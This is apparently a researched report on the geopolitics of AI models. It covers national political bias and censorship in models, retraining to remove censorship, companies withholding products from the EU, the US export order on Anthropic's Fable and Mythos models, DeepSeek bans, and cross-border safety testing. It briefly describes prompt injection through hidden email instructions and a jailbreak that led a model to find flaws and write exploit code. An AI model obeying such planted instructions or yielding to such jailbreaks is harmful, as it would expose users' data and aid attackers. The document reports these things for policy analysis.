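On many other subjects, a model's country is a much weaker guide to its behavior. In their main test, Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write posts based on potentially harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, excluding claims that fact-checking had found to be true. The developer was a better guide to the results than the country. Ministral 14B, from France's Mistral, spread the claim in 91 percent of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 45 percent, and DeepSeek's models were in between.

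Models often respond to open-ended writing prompts in surprisingly similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models, including American and Chinese ones, to write a metaphor about time. Most answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Likely reasons include shared web text, similar training methods and distillation.

Models that share training data aren't necessarily neutral. Waight and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state-approved media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases from memory, so American models have probably learned from some of the same state-approved text as Chinese ones.

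A model built from another doesn't always share its political behavior. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. The smaller models learned much of R1's skill at mathematics and programming but censored at most 0.3 percent of the questions that R1 censored. Probably few of the examples were about Chinese politics. Values can also change when the base model stays the same. Silma, for instance, is a version of Google's Gemma, but in Buyl and colleagues' comparison it was close to Jais and far from Google's Gemini.

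The evidence indicates that many Chinese models handle China's domestic politics very differently from models made elsewhere. Models also differ in how they judge political figures, but these differences are harder to measure and can be as striking between models from the same country as between models from different countries. Outside politics, there is little evidence of large national differences, apart from how well models know particular languages and cultures.

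### Does retraining remove censorship?

A developer with a model's weights can retrain it to remove most refusals. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored, retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them, and released it in 2025 as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues gave R1-1776 their 10,030 questions and found no censored answers. Perplexity reported that it reasoned as well as the original.

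An uncensored answer can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues also obtained uncensored answers from the original R1 and had GPT-4.1 judge whether these or the retrained model's answers were more accurate. It chose the retrained model's answers only 42 percent of the time. An AI judge can make mistakes, but the result is a reason to test a model's factual accuracy separately from whether it refuses to answer.

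The retraining may also be fragile. Rager and colleagues (2025) found little censorship in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. But some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back in a compressed copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. People often compress open models to run them on cheaper hardware, so testing only the full version can miss this censorship.

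*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek R1 model that is associated with support for the Chinese government's positions. More targeted methods may become possible if researchers try to weaken such patterns directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence", which fits the retraining results well.

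Retraining can stop a model from refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but its answer may still draw on text that the Chinese state wrote. Waight and colleagues note that what a model learned from its original training text is harder to remove. The same problem arises with personal data.

Countries that build on Chinese models therefore have some control over these differences, but they have to look for them. AI Singapore didn't design its further training of Qwen to change how the model handles Chinese politics. This hardly matters for a housing assistant, but could matter a great deal if a school or newspaper used the same model.

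## Why do companies withhold AI products from some regions?

Retraining can change how a model answers, but only for people who can get the model in the first place. Companies sometimes delay a product in a region or never release it there, even though no government has ordered them to keep it out. The clearest examples of this regional withholding are American products that reached the European Union late:

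| Product | First release | EU release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months |
| Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app | March 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | About 5 months |
| Live translation with Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | About 3 months |
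| Siri AI on iPhones | Fall 2026 | Not yet | Continuing |

### How geofencing works

To keep a product out of a region, a company has to work out where each user is. For example, if it offers a chatbot in the United States but not in France, it has to identify that a student in Lyon is in France before it can block the student's access.

When a user in France opens an AI company's site, the company receives her IP address, the number used to route the reply back to her. Databases link blocks of these addresses to countries, so the site can turn away visitors with French addresses. She can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes her traffic through a computer in, say, New York, so the site receives that computer's address instead of hers. The company can block addresses that belong to known VPN services, but it will miss some and will also lock out Americans who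 use a VPN for privacy.

The company may then ask for a phone number and reject French ones. If the student tries to pay, the company can tell her card's country from the first digits, which identify the bank that issued it. Apple and Google also tie each app store account to a country and show only the apps available there. She could open an American account, but she would probably need an American way to pay.

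A phone's maker can check more than a website can, including where the phone is and where it was sold. Apple's first AI features for the iPhone, for example, didn't work if both the phone and its owner's account were in the EU, so an American tourist in Paris could still use them. Changing a setting may not get past such checks. In a post titled *Apple Intelligence* on Apple's developer forum, one iPhone owner reports that the features remained unavailable after switching the phone's language and region to the United States.

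Geofences also fail when companies make mistakes. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reports that Apple's AI features briefly went live in China in March 2026, before Apple had approval.

Blocking a region can give a company most of the legal protection it wants even if some users get around the block. EU privacy law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and making a website accessible there doesn't by itself count as offering a service. A company that blocks French IP addresses and refuses French payment cards therefore has good evidence that it isn't offering its service in France.

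### Meta's license and open weights

None of these checks work well for open-weight models. A company can block downloads from European IP addresses, but anyone who already has the file can post another copy. In early 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it on a public file-sharing network.

Meta has used license terms to withhold some models from the European Union. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the license gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the two models that could interpret pictures. The text-only models had no such restriction. The license also exempted people who used a product built on the picture models, so a startup in Berlin couldn't lawfully build an app on them, but its employees could use an American company's app built on them. Such a license mostly stops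 companies that have lawyers and does little to stop hobbyists or criminals.

Meta's decision to withhold some AI products from the EU grew out of a dispute over data. In June 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, but also held back its Meta AI assistant, arguing that without local data Europeans would get a second-rate product. A month later it said it would keep its next models that can interpret images out of the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It still planned to release them in Britain, which has nearly the same privacy law.

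Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025, at first only for text chat. Two months later, it began training on Europeans' public posts, after giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object. But the license for Llama 4, released that April, still excluded EU developers. Every Llama 4 model could interpret images, so this time there was no text-only version they could use instead.

### How often are models late?

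The most thorough count of these delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these models, 11 percent came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

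Europeans have rarely had to wait for the most capable model. GovAI checked which model ranked highest over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The UK never had to wait for the top model, and the EU waited only once, when Claude 3 Opus was missing from Anthropic's web app there for 71 days. European developers still got access at the same time as Americans through Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

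Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies have become more commercial, with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how privacy law applies to language models. It thinks US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than their own regulations, since export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model.

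The researchers judged the most likely cause of each delay from public sources, and they call their conclusions tentative. They attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Presumably the other three had no clear main cause. The 68 cases seem to count a model twice if it was late in both places, because 11 percent of 375 (about 41) plus 7 percent (about 26) is roughly 68.

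The figure of 56 is based on public sources, so it depends partly on what companies chose to disclose, which could bias the results. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation, and it is unlikely to announce that a product isn't good enough yet. But a company that fears an investigation might keep quiet about its legal worries.

GovAI identifies data protection, especially rules on training with personal data, as the main regulatory cause. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to face more obstacles than text models, which matches Meta's decisions about Llama. The study finds no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law caused delays.

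Comparing the EU with the UK helps explain why privacy law causes delays. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, so if the law's wording alone caused the delays, they should be about equally common in both places. They are more common in the EU, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. This is plausible, and Meta gave a similar reason for treating the two places differently. But language may also account for some of the gap, because a company can launch an English-only product more easily in Britain than in Poland or Italy.

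John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delayed access when they write and apply rules for AI. The study provides a reasonable estimate of how often delays happen, but is less informative about how much they matter, because its percentages count a minor model the same as a flagship and a short delay the same as permanent absence. It also covers only four American companies and the models they release, not every feature built on those models. Apple isn't among the four, so the study leaves out the most prominent recent case of withholding.

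### Apple's Siri AI

Apple unveiled Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, on June 8, 2026. The same day, Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that it would leave the assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple Watches there would also lack it, because the watch version needs an iPhone with Siri AI. Macs and the Vision Pro headset would still get it.

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law. It applies to "gatekeepers", which are very large technology companies that control access to a market. The EU has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems as gatekeeper platforms, but not the Mac's. On designated platforms, Apple must give competitors free access to the device features that its own services use. Apple may take strictly necessary and proportionate security measures if it can justify them. Fines can reach 10 percent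 of a company's global turnover.

Siri AI can read a user's messages and act inside other apps. According to Apple, the European Commission's reading of the law would require the company to give any rival assistant the same powers from the day Siri AI launched, without adequate protection. Apple warned that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email, and an assistant that reads the email could follow them, doing a lot of damage if it can also send messages and make purchases.

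Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could use the same features. Apple would have launched Siri AI first and introduced the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The Commission rejected this plan and, according to Apple, every other proposal.

The Commission disputed Apple's account the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from introducing new products, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. According to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, the Commission also said Apple hadn't developed any proposals that complied with the law, and that gatekeepers can't use their operating systems to favor their own AI.

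The two accounts can be reconciled. The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI on a condition, and Apple and the Commission disagree about what Apple has to give its rivals and when. Under Apple's plan, its own assistant could have had a head start of up to 18 months, which is a long time in this market. Apple's worry about hijacking is reasonable, but it also applies to Siri AI.

The tone has softened since June. Reuters reported in *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, held a "constructive" call with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. Schwuchow (2026) noted in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* that by October Apple was also describing its work with the EU as constructive.

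But Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and iPads on December 8, when Cook's successor, John Ternus, visited Berlin. He said Apple wanted to make it available to everyone in a way that protects privacy and security, according to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026). Apple had said in the summer that it was still proposing to let rival companies' models carry out users' requests without keeping their data. Apple has also kept HomeView, its new smart-home display, out of the EU. Neither product has an official launch date there. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) guesses that Siri AI will arrive in spring 2027.

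### Law, cost, unfinished products or pressure?

Apple released Siri AI in the EU on the Mac but not on the iPhone. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to both devices, so neither law is likely to explain why Apple treated them differently. The main legal difference is that the iPhone is subject to the DMA's rules on rivals' access. Meta's legal risk came mostly from privacy law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover, or more than $6 billion for Meta in 2024.

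The Mac version also weakens Apple's security argument. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is willing to offer Siri AI on the Mac, a fairly open system where other companies' software already runs with few restrictions. Phones do hold more sensitive data than most computers, so Apple could reasonably be more careful with them. Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, thinks the security risks of opening up platforms are real but notes that British and American judges have been skeptical of Apple's claims about them, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev.

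Siri AI may also have been unfinished. mobiFlip suspects that Apple blamed the EU partly to distract from an assistant that wasn't ready and lacked many languages, including German. Apple had struggled to finish it, and in May 2026 agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over its late launch, according to MacRumors (2026). But a missing language would affect German users' Macs as well as their iPhones. An unfinished product might have made Apple less eager to reach a deal with the Commission quickly, but it can't explain why only some devices in Europe didn't get Siri AI.

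Cost is hard to separate from law because much of the cost comes from complying. Apple said in *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) that it had delayed live translation and other features because making them work with other companies' products took a lot of engineering. The decision also depends on how much a company loses by waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions, so they lose income every month they stay out of a market. Meta gave Llama away, and Siri AI comes free with a phone that many Europeans will buy anyway. This may partly explain why Meta's rate of delays is so high and why delays became rarer as the other developers became ordinary businesses.

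Some observers think Apple is withholding Siri AI to put pressure on the Commission. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple, suspects that the company hopes frustrated customers will push the Commission to change its position (Van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). Apple hasn't confirmed this. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called Apple's decision "very much a lobbying tactic".

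Apple has openly campaigned against the law. In September 2025, it told the Commission that the DMA "should be repealed" or scaled back, and publicized the features Europeans were missing, according to *Apple is delaying its live translation for Europeans* (Chan, 2025). The Commission refused to consider repeal. Apple also complained at the time that it had to meet almost every request for access from other companies. But a campaign group cited by The Next Web said that, by March 2026, none of 56 formal requests had led Apple to develop a new solution. Meta also lobbied while withholding products. Days before it released Llama 3.2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an open letter calling for clearer European rules on training data.

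None of this proves that pressuring regulators was the main motive, since a company that feared a fine would also complain about the law. Apple's stated reason will look stronger if it releases Siri AI after building a safe way to give rivals access, while bargaining will seem more likely if the release follows a concession in another dispute. For now, legal risk is the best-supported explanation for most of the delays, and pressuring regulators is a plausible additional motive for Apple and Meta.

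### Did the AI Act's enforcement powers change anything?

GovAI's data ends in May 2026, about two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for ten months of the study period, with no clear sign of delays. But companies may take these duties more seriously once the Commission can punish violations.

It is too early to expect a clear answer from release dates. The four companies averaged about four releases a month over the study period. At that rate, they would release about 16 models between August and early December. Even if 11 percent of EU releases were still late or missing, there would be about a 15 percent chance that all 16 arrived on time. The companies probably release models more often now, so a year of data should be more useful.

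Some companies seem to have launched AI models in the EU without all the documents the AI Act requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examined the summaries of training data required by the Act. If the 20 models without a summary were already available in the EU, their developers chose to launch before finishing the documents. The delay of Siri AI is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect on launches, because Apple announced it before August and blamed a different law.

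### What Europeans lose and gain

Most people who have to wait lose a few months of convenience, but developers can lose more. Apple doesn't let developers in the EU test Siri AI features for their iPhone apps, even if most of their customers are elsewhere. In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, Noel133708 asked Apple for a permitted way to test an app meant for customers worldwide. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for requesting access under the DMA. Yet Ternus said in Berlin that European developers were building Siri AI into their apps for customers outside the EU.

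A delay can also protect people. Europeans avoid the early faults of a new assistant that can read their messages and spend their money. The regulator's request for a delay led Meta to give users clearer notices and an easier way to keep their posts out of the training data.

So far, the Commission has gained less from the Siri AI dispute. It wanted rival assistants to have the same access to the iPhone as Apple's. Because Siri AI hasn't launched in the EU, rivals haven't received that access, although they also don't have to compete with Siri AI on iPhones there. If Apple opens the iPhone to them, Europeans could have more choice of assistants than Americans do.

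Withholding an open-weight model can also make safety research harder. A researcher living in Paris had no license to run Llama 4 and look for flaws in it, while someone who wanted to misuse the model could download a copy and ignore the license.

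## What happens when governments block AI models?

Apple chose to keep Siri AI off European iPhones, but the US government imposed restrictions on Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

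Fable and Mythos are versions of the same model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of organizations could use it, through a defensive program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public three days before the letter. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. The case was the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model.

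### Why nationality is harder to check than location

The license requirement covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report on the letter reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic could have met much of the destination requirement with geofencing, but the "foreign person" requirement depends on citizenship and immigration status, which an IP address or a bank card doesn't reveal.

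Suppose two Canadian programmers work in the same office in Seattle, one on a temporary work visa and the other with a green card. Only the visa holder is a "foreign person", because the export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. Both have Canadian passports and American addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts, so Anthropic would need to see their immigration papers to tell them apart.

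Business customers make the problem harder. If a hospital builds Fable into its records system, Anthropic sees requests from the hospital's account and may not know which doctor typed them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises them to look for internal tools and AI agents that could pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a company might be using Fable without having chosen to.

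The number of users also makes it hard to block foreigners by checking nationality. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign, a check that missed one in a thousand would still let 100,000 through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep the models running for Americans who proved their status.

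### How serious was the weakness?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export controls were a last resort. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

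Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. Before the launch, the company had worked with the US and British governments and private testers for thousands of hours without any of them finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the code from Amazon's report. All of them did, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

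If those tests are right, the order didn't keep anything in Amazon's report from foreign attackers, who could have used the Chinese model. The government's best reply is that a small flaw in the safeguards suggests there may be bigger ones, and that the underlying model is unusually dangerous. That justifies more testing and perhaps a pause, but the government has not published an evaluation that shows a bigger flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

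Some critics suspected a different motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that two weeks after the Fable order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. So by late June, at least, officials were worried about more than one company.

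### Is using a model an export?

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule fits an Anthropic engineer from India who handles model weights fairly well, but not an ordinary user, who receives only an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

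The department could argue that access lets foreign developers copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that, under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished software program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied to citizens of every country except the United States.

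These are strong objections, but no court has ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law didn't require one.

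### The terms of the reversal

The department backed down in two steps. On June 26 it allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The list was much easier to apply than the original rule, because Anthropic only had to know which organization a user belonged to. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

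In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and fix them, tell officials about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

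The deal gave the US government more influence over future releases, but it gave other governments no assurance of access. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organizations and was still working with officials on access for foreign partners.

The government could also block a model again. In the June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. A June 2 executive order asks developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they decline.

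### How allied governments reacted

The order came at an awkward time for Europe. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It was also preparing to join Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative. "We are a trusted partner," European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026), arguing that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

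Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to have its own language models and open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

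The Decoder reports that some European researchers called for a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. An ordinary contract wouldn't have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An agreement between governments might work better, though the United States would have to accept limits on a power it had just started using. Buying from several countries, as Carney suggested, is cheaper than building a frontier model, but it helps only if the alternatives are good enough.

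### Who blocks whom?

Other governments and companies restrict AI in different ways, and open-weight models escape some of these blocks:

| Block | Who loses access | Layer | Main reason | Do open weights escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable and Mythos | Foreigners; in practice, everyone | Access to the models | Cyberattacks | Doesn't arise, since both models are closed |
| Early DeepSeek bans | Mostly government staff; the public in Italy | Apps and online services | Privacy and security | Often |
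| US order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek's products and others built on them | Data and supply-chain security | No |
| US companies' exclusions | Users in China and some Chinese-owned companies | Accounts and APIs | Security and copying | Yes |
| China's limits on foreign services | The public in China | Websites, apps and public services | Political control and security | For private use |
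| China's draft export controls | Foreign buyers of restricted technology | Models, agents and computing clusters | Security and misuse | Existing releases do |

### Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and the first bans followed within days. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data after DeepSeek said European law didn't apply to it. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government systems. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). DeepSeek also suspended new downloads of its app there at the privacy regulator's request and resumed them in April after changing its privacy policy.

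In most of these cases, governments worried that Chinese authorities could demand the conversations that DeepSeek's service stores in China. The Italian order stopped Italians from using DeepSeek's app, but a company in Milan could still run the model on its own servers, because a local copy sends no data to DeepSeek.

The US order is much broader. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on July 24, 2026, but the public learned of it only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, though they can ask for exceptions. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It excludes national security systems,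 but Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

This order also applies when an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. The privacy argument is weaker for a local copy, but other risks remain, such as behavior that DeepSeek or someone else has hidden in the model.

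The limits of the DeepSeek ban are hard to define because other developers have built on the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and a contractor may not know that a tool it bought contains one of them. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking such products as a major challenge.

### American companies and Chinese users

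The main American developers don't offer their services in China. OpenAI had never supported China, but programmers there could often reach its API through intermediaries until July 2024, when OpenAI began blocking traffic from the country. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to some business customers in China through its own cloud.

Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also barred any company that is more than 50 percent owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever it operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may not use Claude, even though Claude is available there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to build competing ones. An ownership rule is easier to apply than a nationality rule, because Anthropic can ask companies for their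 registration papers. But people can lie when they sign up, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation suggest.

Neither company's rules reach open-weight models, so a developer in Shanghai can still run Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

China also keeps most American chatbots from its public. Its national internet filter blocks ChatGPT's website, and its 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators take technical steps against foreign services that break Chinese rules. The measures don't apply to companies that use a model only internally, but a public chatbot built on Llama needs a filing like any other. Because the two countries' blocks overlap, most people in China still couldn't use ChatGPT even if OpenAI made it available there.

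### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

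The Chinese draft is nearly the reverse of the Fable order, which treated access to a model as an export even though the model stayed on American servers. Under the draft, a bank in Jakarta could use a restricted model over the internet, but the developer might need a license to install it in the bank's own data center. The controls could therefore affect products like Zhipu's "sovereign" systems, which customers buy partly because nobody abroad can switch them off.

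The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or research papers have already made public, so AI Singapore would keep the version of Qwen it has. New open releases would get a simplified licensing process. Countries that build on Chinese models have a large stake in how simple that process is, since even a quick license would let Beijing refuse a release. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

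### Did blocks change what anyone bought?

Politicians called the Fable order a wake-up call, but spending that it caused is much harder to find. The EU released its main package on technological sovereignty on June 3, nine days before the order (Fortune, 2026), and had announced a €20 billion plan for large AI computing centers in February 2025. The order can't have prompted either, though it may have helped both politically.

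The most direct link between the order and a purchase is in France. In June 2026, the country's domestic intelligence agency said it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a product from the French firm ChapsVision. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that France pointed to the Anthropic case when it announced the switch. However, the order didn't affect Palantir, and French officials had wanted a domestic replacement for years. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has made a similar change. The order may have affected when governments made these decisions or how they explained them, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

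Companies also provide some evidence. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, told The Verge that American businesses were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. He is in a good position to notice, but this is one executive's impression, with no count of contracts. When OpenAI tightened its block on China in 2024, Chinese suppliers including Baidu and Zhipu offered free credits and help with switching. The offers show that these suppliers expected to gain customers, but not how many they gained.

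The US order on DeepSeek must have some effect on what agencies buy, but the effect may be small. Some agencies, including the Navy and NASA, had already told staff not to use DeepSeek in early 2025, and nobody has published a count of the products that agencies had to remove in 2026.

Fable's absence was probably too short to show up in purchasing data. It lasted less than three weeks, government purchases often take months, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. A better test would compare how much companies in Canada and the United States spent on non-American models before June 2026 and a year later. If Canadian spending rose faster, the order would be a plausible explanation, provided prices and model quality changed in the same way in both countries.

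In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. Their first paper found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting around the block rose. A later paper, with data on more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. The disagreement is a reason for caution about both papers, but the first suggests that some users start looking for a way around a block within days.

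## Do safety evaluations work across borders?

A government deciding whether to buy or block a foreign model can find out how dangerous it is by running a safety evaluation, a structured test of the model's dangerous abilities, safeguards or tendencies. The test questions and the software that runs them are easy to share across borders. It is harder to get access to the right model and to agree on what a score means.

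### What an evaluator needs

Suppose Kenya's AI safety institute wants to know whether a chatbot would help a fraudster write phishing messages in Kiswahili. The institute needs realistic requests, people who can judge the answers, enough computing power, and the version of the chatbot that Kenyans use. It also needs permission, because testing safeguards looks a lot like misuse. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. For some subjects the institute needs secret information too, because a tester can't tell how dangerous an answer about a virus is without knowing what a truly dangerous answer would contain.

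The easiest way to test a model is through its public service. The institute tests the same system customers use, including any filters, but can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. The company can change the model at any time, and it receives every test question, so the institute can't keep its questions secret from the company.

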